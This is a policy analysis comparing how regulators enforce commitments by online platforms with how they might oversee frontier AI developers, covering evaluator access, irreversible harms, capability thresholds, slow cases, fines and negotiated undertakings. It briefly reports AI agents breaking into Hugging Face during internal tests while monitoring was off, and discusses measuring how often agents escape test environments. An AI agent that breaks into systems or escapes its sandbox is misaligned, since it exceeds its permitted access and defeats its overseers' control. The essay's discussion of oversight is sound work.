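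Outsiders can't question an unreleased model, and often don't know that it exists. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that Brussels had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The AI Act may not fill this gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

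Regulators could see much more than the public. Under the Commission's July rules, its evaluators can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Such secrecy would have helped in the tests of the EU hate speech code, when the companies knew roughly when to expect the testers. The Commission chooses the outside experts, whereas Facebook and Twitter hired their own assessors. It must also consider whether the experts had a contract with any developer in the previous twelve months. In 2026 outside evaluators with access to one developer's internal monitoring found gaps, which the developer then addressed.

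Access to a model still doesn't reveal how the company's staff behaved. For example, a model's weights wouldn't show that monitoring was off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack. A checker would need the company's logs and a right to question its employees, much like the access a corporate monitor has under a deferred prosecution agreement.

### Whether harm can be undone

Amazon can delete a fake review and recalculate the rating, and the FTC could send Fashion Nova's customers about $16 each. Some AI harms are just as easy to repair. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds, its developer can correct it and pay the customers who lost money. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it everywhere at once, whereas Facebook removed groups that their organisers soon reopened.

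But nobody can undo a break-in or take back stolen model weights. A recall order also can't remove copies people have already downloaded, so it does little once a developer has published its weights. In this respect AI is closer to the exploitation cases, where paying a victim doesn't remove every copy of a video.

Delay therefore matters more for AI developers than for platforms. Facebook restricted repeat traders in fake reviews more than nine months late, and in the meantime shoppers bought some bad products. A developer that was nine months late in protecting its weights might have lost them by then. The Commission's rules allow for this risk by letting it order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer broke the Act.

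### Promises with a number in them

Anyone can check Meta's promise of a reporting tool within two clicks by counting the clicks. Most numbers in AI law, by contrast, determine which companies the law covers. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company became a "frontier developer" once it trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. To count as "large", a developer also needed $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Operations can also be counted, but they are a rough guide to danger because a developer can make a model more capable through better data or methods without using more of them.

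The thresholds that matter most for safety, such as the point at which a model becomes dangerously good at hacking, are much harder to measure. Developers have mostly set these thresholds themselves, and they judge for themselves when a model has crossed one. A promise to stop at a "critical" level could therefore cause the same arguments as AliExpress's promise of "robust" checks.

Promises about procedure, such as running monitors on every test or reporting an escape within 72 hours, are easier to check. Evaluators can also measure some kinds of behaviour. To be 95% confident that an agent escapes from its test environment in fewer than one run in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs without an escape (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). They can automate that many runs, whereas Australia's eSafety could not have opened 30,000 dummy accounts on Roblox. The result would hold only for the kinds of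 task tested, though, and customers will give the agent other kinds.

### Slow cases and fast models

Investigations of platforms have often taken years. *The Digital Service’s Act Main Character* (Peers, 2025) points out that the EU published the Digital Services Act on the day Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. More than three years later, the Commission imposed its first fine for breaking the Act, on the same company.

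If a developer replaced its main model every four months, it would do so seven times during a case as long as Meta's 31 months, and four times during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait. By then, a promise about only the model that prompted the case would have little effect. X's Irish undertaking has a similar weakness, because it covers posts from only 87 days. To remain useful, the terms would have to apply to every model the company trains, just as Facebook's 2019 settlement required a privacy review of every new or modified product.

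Under its rules, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the systemic risk from a model changes significantly. It can also impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, which court proceedings can extend. A developer therefore can't avoid a fine just by retiring the model, though a fine imposed five years later doesn't help the people the model harmed.

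AI developers may also be able to comply faster than platforms. Meta has four months to redesign its reporting forms, while a developer can sometimes change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. But the developer can reverse the change just as quickly, so one test soon after the deadline would be even weaker evidence of continued compliance for a chatbot than for a website.

### A handful of companies

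Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Britain's CMA, by contrast, had to check the websites of more than 100 businesses for policies on fake reviews. A regulator with fewer than ten companies to watch could station staff at each one.

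A regulator would still need enough staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That would be four for each developer if it had nine to watch. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

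Because there are few frontier developers, it is also possible to ask them all for the same promise at once. This reduces displacement, which probably undermined the Craigslist agreement because Craigslist's rivals had promised nothing. The White House has already tried something similar. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A common promise would still not bind developers in other countries or smaller companies below the threshold, and customers could move to them.

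### What a promise costs the company

Many of the platforms' promises, such as Facebook's on fake reviews, cost them little. The main exception is scam advertising, where platforms made slower progress. AI developers have also made promises that cost them little, such as DeepSeek's on its disclaimer.

A promise to delay a powerful model is far more expensive to keep. Suppose a two-month delay costs the developer in the table €2 billion in sales. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €1.2 billion, so breaking the promise would save the company €800 million even if the Commission was certain to catch it and impose the maximum. Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum would be €2.4 billion before daily payments, so keeping the promise would be cheaper only if the chance of a maximum fine was above 83% (2 ÷ 2.4).

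This leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and the threat of a recall, any of which could cost more than the fine. Companies also don't always do what is most profitable. OpenAI's safety committee has asked for delays when no fine was threatened, and Facebook was late in keeping a promise that would have cost it very little. Still, a regulator that wants an expensive promise kept would be safer with the power to block the release than with the power to fine the company afterwards.

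### The case for negotiating, and who gains from it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic argument for negotiated compliance in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators should begin with persuasion and become tougher only if a company failed to respond. They pictured the options as a pyramid, with advice and warnings at the wide base, penalties above them and the loss of a company's licence at the top. Most cases should end near the base, because the company knows that tougher measures can follow. Persuasion is cheaper than litigation, and a regulator that punishes well-meaning companies too early may turn them against it.

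This works only if the company believes the regulator will go further. Facebook had little reason to believe that in 2020, and it faced no penalty for its delay. The EU's power to recall a model gives the AI Office a credible final sanction. In the United States, Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as formalising what the Trump administration already does, so a final sanction may exist there without settled law behind it.

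Critics object that negotiation favours the regulated company, which knows its products better than the regulator does and can offer terms that suit it. The EU's hate speech code supports this objection, since the 2025 version commits companies only to best efforts to review two-thirds of notices within a day, although they had once averaged 90%. The gap in knowledge is probably wider with AI. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic was lobbying, not settling a case, but a regulator should expect similar terms if a developer writes the first draft of a settlement.

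Companies can also be the weaker side in negotiations with regulators. Marina Nehme, an Australian law professor, asked in *Enforceable Undertakings: Are They Procedurally Fair?* (2010) whether companies have enough protection when they negotiate under the threat of a court case. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, according to Curi. An undertaking that a company signs mainly to escape political pressure may be no better for safety than one the company wrote itself.

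There is less research on whether promises change companies, and it comes from other industries. In *Restorative Justice in Business Regulation?* (2004), Christine Parker considered the Australian consumer regulator's undertakings promising because, unlike a fine, they require a company to work out what went wrong and repair it. But in a survey of 999 large Australian businesses, published in 2006, Parker and Vibeke Nielsen found that many had only partly implemented their systems for complying with competition and consumer law. Enforcement by the regulator tended to improve those systems. The Commonwealth Bank's conduct fits these findings, since it promised a review of its marketing while it was still sending millions of unlawful messages.

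The American law professor Veronica Root Martinez argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public should learn more about what monitors achieve. Monitors' reports usually stay confidential, so researchers can't compare monitorships to find out which ones worked. If the auditors that American developers must hire by the end of December report only to the company or the government, researchers won't be able to compare their audits either.

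To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to get the same information as the regulator, take part in the negotiations and have the right to sue companies themselves. None of the procedures available to AI regulators goes that far. The FTC takes public comments on proposed orders, and the Digital Services Act gives researchers some data. Under the European Commission's rules for AI developers, the only outsider with a right to comment before the Commission closes a case is a business that builds on the developer's model and whose complaint started the case.
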